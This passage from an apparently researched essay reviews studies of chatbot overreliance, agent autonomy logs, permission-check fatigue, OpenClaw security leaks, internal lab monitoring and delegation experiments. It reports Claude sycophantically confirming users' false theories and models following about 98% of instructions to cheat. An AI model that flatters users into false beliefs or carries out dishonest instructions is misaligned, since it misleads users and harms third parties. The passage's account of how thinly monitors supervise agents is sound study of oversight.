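Milder cases are much more common, occurring in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations for each of the three kinds of potential. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Software featured in about 40% of Claude's conversations, but programming featured in only 4.2% of ChatGPT's messages. Claude's average rate may therefore be too low for a chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters.

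The rates depend on a classifier whose accuracy for severe cases is uncertain. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence because the scale has only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for everything except the severe cases. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases of potential false belief. The rates could also be too low, since the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

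The summaries of these conversations are more informative than the exact rates. Some users asked what to text a romantic partner, sent Claude's wording unchanged and came back for the next line, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. Others presented a theory that people were following them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Claude more often agreed with what users already believed than made up claims of its own. Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves and rarely disputed its answers.

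This kind of overreliance can be hard for a company to notice, because users like it. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for overreliance were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. Ratings were below average when users had apparently acted against their values, and some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they still believed them.

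A company that trained its chatbot to maximise such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The satisfaction scores in the ChatGPT study call for similar caution. Self-expression, which includes chitchat, relationships and role play, scored highest, with more than seven interactions classified as good for every bad one. That may reflect real comfort, but the scores don't show whether users were comforted or flattered.

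In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, new models may have behaved differently, or people with ordinary technical complaints may have stopped leaving ratings as the models improved. The rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation.

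The Rutgers panel offers evidence of a more ordinary kind of trust. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of conversations about politics and cited an outside source in only 0.36%. Those who disputed an answer mostly restated an opinion they already had. These figures almost certainly understate how often users check answers, because the chat doesn't record when someone looks at a newspaper's website in another window. But they suggest that users rarely correct a chatbot when it is wrong about politics.

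### What the use is worth

The same records also show much apparently useful activity. Users asked for tutoring or teaching in about one in ten ChatGPT messages, and for general how-to advice in another 8.5%. By July 2025, users expressed satisfaction in their next message more than four times as often as dissatisfaction, up from about three times in late 2024.

Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave people in the United States a consumer surplus of at least $97 billion in 2024. Consumer surplus is the value people get beyond what they pay. Collis and Brynjolfsson inferred the figure from experiments in which people's choices revealed how much they valued access. If about 40% of US adults used generative AI that year, that is roughly $900 per user.

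That is a substantial benefit, and an assessment that counted only harms would miss it. But the method measures benefit by how much users value the service. Someone who enjoys having a false theory confirmed therefore adds to the surplus, as does a fraudster who values writing letters faster, and the loss to the fraudster's victim isn't counted. The estimate can't be weighed directly against the disempowerment figures, because those aren't in money terms and may involve some of the same conversations.

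### Who and what the records leave out

The 2025 ChatGPT study excluded banned accounts, deleted conversations, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, users who said they were under 18, and users who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages. There were good reasons for these exclusions, including privacy, but they make the study unsuitable for measuring misuse.

Suppose 1,000 of every million accounts are used for fraud, and the company finds and bans 900 of them. A study of the remaining accounts would include only a tenth of the fraudulent ones. The better the company became at catching fraud, the rarer it would appear. Deleted conversations could bias the results in the same direction, since people with something to hide have more reason to delete. Leaving out minors removes another group that risk assessors worry about, and the Rutgers results also cover only adults.

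Even misuse that remains in a sample may not show up in the results. OpenAI's categories describe the form of help and have no label for harmful purposes, so a phishing email would count as writing. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations with users who displayed malicious intent, because they thought an AI should not empower such users. Evidence about misuse therefore has to come mainly from investigations of suspicious accounts.

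Rare uses also go unreported for statistical reasons. Signals withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer messages. In a monthly sample of one million, a use that makes up one message in 10,000 would account for about 100 messages, so its figure would be withheld even if it had its own category. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, the same use could amount to 260,000 messages a day. OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out whether a particular message is in the data. The noise barely affects a category as large as writing but can obscure a very small one.

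Shares of conversations are also a poor guide to shares of people. Health was the main subject of about a tenth of conversations in the Rutgers panel, but 49% of people had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject. The panel averaged about 52 conversations per person over the year. If one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, as on Claude, up to 4% of such a panel could have one in a year. If a few people had most of these conversations, the share would be much smaller, but those people would be much worse off. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their data can't distinguish these cases.

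Most of the evidence also comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. They have published some unwelcome findings, including the rise in disempowerment potential. OpenAI also released the instructions for most of its classifiers, though not the one that measures satisfaction. But outsiders can't rerun the studies on the original conversations or find out which analyses the companies chose not to publish.

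In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on how people use AI, and that they often analyze it to answer their own questions. Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude and interpret the totals, but ran the data collection itself. Rutgers avoided this dependence by getting chats directly from users. However, its method reaches only people willing to share their chats with researchers, who are unlikely to include anyone planning a fraud.

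## What records of AI agents show about how much control users hand over

A chat record shows what somebody asked, but not what they did with the answer. An agent carries out the request, so its logs also show which actions the user allowed, whether the user approved them first, and when the user stepped in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions with agents from late 2025 and early 2026 to estimate how much control people hand over.

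### How long agents work alone

The study combines two kinds of logs. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands for the user. Because Anthropic runs Claude Code itself, the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second comes from agents that thousands of customers have built on Claude. For these agents, the researchers could see only single actions, known as tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message, and couldn't link them into sessions. Claude classified the logs.

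Claude Code mostly works in short bursts. After an instruction, it runs for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and that figure hardly changed over several months. Only the longest bursts grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

The figure rose steadily, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models are probably not the whole cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. The figure then fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled by mid-February, which brought in beginners, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work.

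Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but the model succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time. A user who would have to fix the failures has a good reason to give it less autonomy. The evidence from Anthropic's own staff is more persuasive. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

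### From approving to watching

Claude Code's default at the time was to ask the user before every action, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single bursts of work by the agent), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

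Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently and have not simply stopped paying attention, because they did not interrupt less often than beginners. A beginner who approves each step seldom needs to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, safety depends on whether a person can intervene at the right moment, and a law that required approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

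The same figures can also be read less reassuringly. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input no matter how closely users watch. They also interrupt mostly to get the job done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone can correct an agent's misunderstanding about a database without noticing the command that makes the database public. Experienced users also let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

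The rise in automatic approval may not show how individuals change, either. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, and people who disliked its mistakes may have left early. Others may have needed time to find the setting.

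Users also keep some control because the agent stops to ask them questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of the time it stopped to request approval. These stops help only if they come at the right moments, which the study couldn't establish.

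According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests by August 2026, and most paid testers in an experiment missed a dangerous request that researchers had planted. Other figures in the same source suggest that many users no longer wanted to be asked.

| What users of Claude Code did, mid-2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule that lets some commands run without approval (command-line users) | 49.5% of users |
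| Switched off permission checks at least once, or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |
| Started a session with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Rejected a plan that Claude presented for approval | 39% of plans |

Anthropic published these figures when it was about to drop manual approval as the default, so it had a reason to present manual approval as a weak safeguard. Still, the contrast between commands and plans suggests that carelessness is not the whole reason people stop checking. A plan comes up once and shapes everything that follows, while requests to run a command can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. If a programmer spends ten seconds on each request and one in 10,000 is dangerous, they will spend about 28 hours reading harmless requests for every dangerous one. Skipping that work is sensible if the worst outcome is a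 lost test file, but not if it is a leaked customer database, and the programmer has to tell the two cases apart while clicking through hundreds of similar messages.

### What people keep for themselves

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions.

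People therefore keep most of the control over goals but hand over most of the control over means. This is sensible for much ordinary work, but many accidents arise from the means. For example, a user who asks an agent to free some disk space has chosen the goal but lets the agent decide which files to delete.

People who knew more about a task handed over more of it. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's. Much of this gap comes from experts doing different work. Among comparable sessions, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% in total. Experts still delegated more, which suggests that people don't delegate mainly out of laziness or ignorance. Novices' sessions ended in verifiable success, such as code passing its tests, only 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users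 at intermediate level and above.

These habits may not carry over to other fields. Software is unusually easy to supervise because programmers can test code by running it, which lawyers can't do with a contract. Yet managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups of users outside software, and the share of sessions spent writing documents or analysing data doubled to about 20%. These users may check more carefully and delegate more slowly, or they may copy the programmers' habits in work where watching the agent catches fewer mistakes.

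The newer study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which no person takes part in the session. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, so people probably supervise less of Claude Code's total work than either study suggests.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents its customers had built. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

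The 73% is probably too high. When researchers checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For instance, a log can contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, which the logs wouldn't show.

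Human involvement was also lower for complex tasks, at 67% of tool calls compared with 87% for the simplest. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. So people tend to supervise least where an agent has the most opportunities to go wrong, although complex tasks aren't always dangerous. Writing a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, is hard but usually harmless.

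The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and agents take many actions per task. If irreversible actions occurred at random, an agent that took 40 actions would have a 27% chance of taking at least one. They probably cluster by task, though, so that an agent answering customers takes many and an agent editing code takes almost none. Most irreversible actions are harmless, and a reversible one can do damage if nobody notices it in time. The percentages don't show how many of the irreversible actions a person was watching, which matters more for risk than either figure alone.

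Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most were low-risk. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The riskiest group of actions, hiding code that steals access keys, scored 6.0 for risk, but the researchers believe that many of these were security tests. They also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. Because the study omits tasks that only a few customers performed, it could easily miss a rare and dangerous use.

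Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Long programming jobs take many calls, so this figure overstates the share of agents used for programming. But it suggests that in early 2026 most other professions had barely begun to use agents.

### OpenClaw

Anthropic's logs cover only agents that run on its own models. OpenClaw is open-source software that people install themselves, so they decide what it can access. It appeared in November 2025. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, says in *OpenClaw* that the software was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot.

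Users gave OpenClaw a great deal of access. Fast Company Middle East describes full control over reading and writing files on the user's computer, and access to connected accounts, including email addresses and phone numbers. Crypto News Australia's *AI Agent Boom Turns Risky*, which reports on findings by the security firm CertiK, says OpenClaw reached hundreds of thousands of developers and millions of users. These figures are hard to verify because people can copy open-source software without registering, and many may have tried it once and stopped.

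OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that more than 1,800 exposed OpenClaw installations had leaked passwords, access keys and other sensitive data by the end of January 2026. In February, an expert told Fortune (2026) that giving such agents more access makes them "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) records that Meta and other large technology companies banned OpenClaw. CertiK counted more than 100 vulnerabilities and 280 security advisories.

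Some of the danger to OpenClaw users came from strangers, through add-ons called skills. A security researcher manipulated the rankings to put one skill at the top, and people around the world downloaded it, in effect giving a stranger access to their computers because of its ranking. The skill was harmless, but a criminal could have used the same trick to attack them.

Reports of actual losses are less precise than reports of exposure. The OECD's database, which uses machine-written summaries, mentions "significant data breaches and property harm" without giving a sum. Fast Company Middle East says attackers had already exploited the flaws in multiple incidents, and Crypto News Australia warns of stolen cryptocurrency. If OpenClaw had a million users, 1,800 exposed installations would be fewer than one in 500. The true proportion could be higher, since the count dates from the software's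 first months and covers only installations that somebody found.

The case is most useful as evidence about why people delegate. Hobbyists gave OpenClaw broad powers, so competition can't be the only reason. Companies that do face fierce competition banned it, but their bans applied to one insecure product, and the same companies may use other agents heavily. Early users of an experimental agent are also bolder than most people.

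### AI companies as users

AI developers know the faults of AI better than most customers do, and they face strong competition. How they use their own agents is therefore a good test of whether knowing the faults or facing competition has more influence on how much control users hand over.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that some people mistook this figure for a share of engineers. The Decoder puts the share of code at over 90% and reports that human review is now the bottleneck. Gwern had used Amdahl's law to predict this bottleneck.

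The share of code an agent writes is still a weak measure of control, because an engineer may specify in detail what the agent has to write. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more direct estimate, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of the work with full autonomy.

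Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks collected from internal messages and documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each one was. Claude was therefore assessing its own contribution, and any tendency the two models share to overrate or underrate it would affect the figures.

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and supervision at that scale relies heavily on software. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. Engineers also see what their own agents produce, so these reviews are far from the only human check. But even a company with the money and expertise to supervise its agents closely doesn't have people read most of what they do.

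Outsiders can verify little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

Google DeepMind described a more modest handover, reporting in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and concluded that people remained involved even as some parts became automated. The 88% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26%, because it covers code changes, while Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of research tasks. The 88% could also include changes to which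 a person contributed only one comment. Both companies delegate a lot of work but still keep people involved in most of it.

### How the 2012 predictions fared

Karnofsky wrongly predicted that people would by default use advanced AI as a tool rather than an agent. Companies now sell agents as ordinary products, hobbyists install them for fun, and AI developers use them to build new models. Turning a tool into an agent was also as easy as Tallinn had said. Anthropic quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Tallinn's "master" program closely fits that definition.

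Karnofsky's explanation has held up better than his forecast. He expected people to let software act only once they were very confident that it was safe, and experienced users of Claude Code do use automatic approval more than beginners. But many users of OpenClaw can't have had good reason to be that confident. The expert who spoke to Fortune doubted that average users would fully understand its security problems, so they may not have known how dangerous it was. Their ignorance would partly excuse them, but the prediction would still fail, because most people who use a powerful system will not be security experts.

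The logs fit Yudkowsky's view that people drop checks that aren't worth the effort. Users approve routine commands with little scrutiny but reject many plans. The evidence on permission requests is less reassuring, because it suggests that people also stop checking effectively while still appearing to check. Yudkowsky's argument was about designers leaving people out, and it didn't cover this problem.

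Gwern's claim that people prefer results to advice looks right for programming but remains unsettled elsewhere. Practical guidance is still the largest category of ChatGPT use, and in early 2026 agents did little work outside software. That may change as agents improve, or people may keep wanting advice about their health or their marriage because they intend to decide for themselves. Usage logs don't provide evidence for or against Gwern's other argument, that systems learn better by acting.

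Pinker's narrow claim also survives, because people have handed over control gradually and nobody in these records gave an untested machine all of it.

The adoption of agents doesn't settle Karnofsky's largest question, because he was writing about a machine vastly more intelligent than humans, and most of the actions in Anthropic's logs are ones that people can inspect and reverse. People might be more cautious with a system whose mistakes were permanent, or they might keep the habits they had formed with safer ones. Tallinn expected pressure to stop waiting for humans, but so far people remain involved. They still make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code and contribute to most code changes at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic, Claude did no research and development without human involvement in August 2026, but the share in which people only supervised had grown from under 1% to about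 a quarter in six months.

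## Experiments on trust, delegation and harmful tasks

AI agents' logs record which requests users approved, but not whether users read them first. An experimenter can test this by planting a mistake and counting how many people catch it. Psychologists did this with simulated cockpit computers more than two decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers have since run controlled experiments to test whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them, and whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work.

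### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own watching and thinking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Half had a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the computer usually was. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without it. Students using the computer also followed its wrong recommendations about two thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

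Such a computer can still be worth having. Suppose people catch everything it points out and 59% of the rest. If it points out a share $f$ of all events, they do better with it than without it when

$$f + 0.59\,(1-f) > 0.97$$

which requires $f$ to be above about 93%. A computer that misses one event in ten would leave them worse off than having none. The threshold would be different for trained pilots, who have more practice than students and more to lose.

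People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants bet a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts and seen its mistakes were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the person. Across five experiments, the human forecasters' average errors were 15% to 97% larger than the model's, so rejecting the model tended to cost participants money.

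Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then change their guess. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some people it came from an algorithm and others it came from other people. On average, the first group moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice, and the second group moved theirs 30%.

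These results conflict less than their names suggest. People guessing weights had seen no mistakes and could blend the advice with their own judgement. Many of the people betting on forecasts had seen the model make mistakes, and they had to accept or reject it outright. Bettors who hadn't seen its record were much more willing to choose it. So people seem to start out fairly trusting and lose trust once they see errors.

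Trust depends on which errors people can see. Someone who gets the wrong train time from a chatbot will soon notice and trust it less, but may never learn that it was wrong about a drug. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed beginners in a laboratory, where a failed experiment can expose bad advice. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who used AI became less convinced that it helped them, while people who had only the internet became more convinced that AI would have helped.

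### Warnings, explanations and effort

Developers can try to reduce overreliance by making a system express uncertainty or explain its answers. Experiments suggest that expressing uncertainty helps somewhat, but that explanations can increase overreliance.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine introduced its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers inserted the expressions of doubt, so the experiment can't show what happens when a real model is confident and wrong. It also can't show whether people would start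 to ignore a phrase they read every day.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how a model's explanations affected 308 people answering factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. A likely reason is that a wrong answer can be explained as fluently as a right one. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can check sources outside the conversation, and they can spot a contradiction themselves.

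People also check less when checking takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the mistakes they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who already favoured automation missed more errors than sceptics did. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. The effort result fits the rule that people drop checks when the effort outweighs the expected benefit, and it may help explain why users of programming agents approve nearly every request. The payment result fits the rule less well, although small bonuses may be too weak a test.

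### Four weeks with a chatbot

People can also come to depend on a chatbot emotionally. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

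People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. The regression coefficient for daily time was 0.10 for dependence, on a five-point scale, and 0.03 for loneliness, on a four-point scale. But participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused these differences. Someone going through a divorce that month, for example, might have become lonelier and so talked to the chatbot more.

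The comparison between voice and text is stronger because the researchers assigned people to one or the other. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than those who used text, and those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. The advantage disappeared with heavy use. Voice also led people to spend longer with the chatbot, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text. Comparing people at equal times leaves out this effect, so giving people a voice chatbot may be less beneficial overall than those scores suggest.

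The topic of conversation also mattered. People assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points) than those who chose their own topics, but scored 0.06 points lower on dependence. A company that steered users away from personal conversations might therefore not make them less dependent.

Across all groups, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused both changes. The trial therefore can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse for people than not using one.

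Participants talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and average dependence after the first week was 1.45 out of 5. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for hours. It is also too small to study rare reactions. If a severe reaction affected one user in 1,000, about 37% of trials this size would include no cases of it, but a million people would have it if a billion used the system.

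### Cheating through a machine

People who would not lie themselves might still let a machine lie for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

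In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report die rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for what to report for each number rolled. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, in which the reports were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Unlike the rule writers, people who used the dial could leave the method to the program and did not have to spell out any lie.

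A second study, with 801 people, was the same except that those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, and the table includes only those who delegated and the control group.

| How people reported the rolls | Approximate honesty in both studies | 95% interval, compulsory delegation | 95% interval, voluntary delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
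| Through a program with explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Through a program trained on chosen examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Through a program with a goal on a dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they could avoid saying exactly how, but not that honesty would fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules. Vagueness can't explain that fall, because these people had to state the lie in full. Perhaps writing a dishonest rule once is easier than lying ten times, or perhaps people feel less responsible when a program gives the false report.

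The researchers' measure of honesty probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. They counted only one of its seven positions as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have chosen that position 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. They counted someone one notch away from full accuracy as a partial cheat. Vague instructions did increase cheating, since the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. But the drop to 15% does not mean that 85% of people wanted to cheat as much as possible.

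The third study tested written instructions, which is how people mostly direct chatbots and agents. Its 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. Participants didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. People may therefore make fewer dishonest requests of a language model than they would with a profit dial, even though they can give either one a vague goal.

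The larger difference was in how the agents responded. The researchers paid 975 other people to act as human agents and gave them a financial reason to comply, but in this study and a later one about taxes, they followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. Of the 390 people writing instructions, 55 told the machine to cheat fully. An agent with a 98% compliance rate would cheat fully for 54 of them, compared with 22 for an agent with a 40% rate. At those rates, replacing human agents with models would more than double full cheating, even if no more people asked for it.

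Warnings to the models reduced compliance, but a general reminder about fairness had little effect on the newer ones. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting the die roll and came at the end of the user's message, but a developer can't write a separate prohibition for every possible lie. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so their compliance rates may not apply to current ones.

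In the tax study, which was closer to ordinary life, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had an agent declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%. The difference is small but statistically significant, and two percentage points of all declared income would be a large sum for a tax office. The machines again followed about 60% of the requests for full cheating, far more than the human agents did.

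Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people who let artificial agents play for them cooperated more in a game where each group member decides how much to give towards preventing a shared loss. The incentives may explain the contrast with the die-roll task, because a selfish instruction in the group game could hurt the person who gave it. Many real uses of agents are more like the die-roll task, since a false review or an inflated expense claim harms somebody else.

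### Beginners in the laboratory

The danger from the few people who want to cause mass harm depends heavily on whether AI can supply skills they lack. Before 2025, public studies of this question mostly had people write plans or look up information, and the few that involved laboratory work were small or short.

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the methods. The AI group could use the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, without the classifiers that normally block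 dangerous requests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks.

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

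Other results were more favourable to AI. At growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend. The steps aren't independent tests, though, because the same people went through them in order and anyone who got stuck early missed all the later ones.

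After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model to get more information from the results. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. It is still the best available estimate of the effect's size, and it makes a fivefold improvement from these models on these tasks unlikely.

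The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

Others made the same mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results in advance: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median predicted success rate was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, because they badly overestimated beginners, but they seem to have judged the help from AI better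 than the other groups. They predicted the smallest relative benefit, a factor of about 1.3, which is close to the 1.42 from the combined analysis.

### What held the beginners back

One explanation for the weak result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better text from a model will help only a little.

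Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI: many people in the AI group had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Participants had to choose these materials before part of the hands-on work, and could do so entirely on a computer. The original count showed 56 people in the AI group requesting the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeding, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But only 29 people had entered the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, so their success rate was up to 41%.

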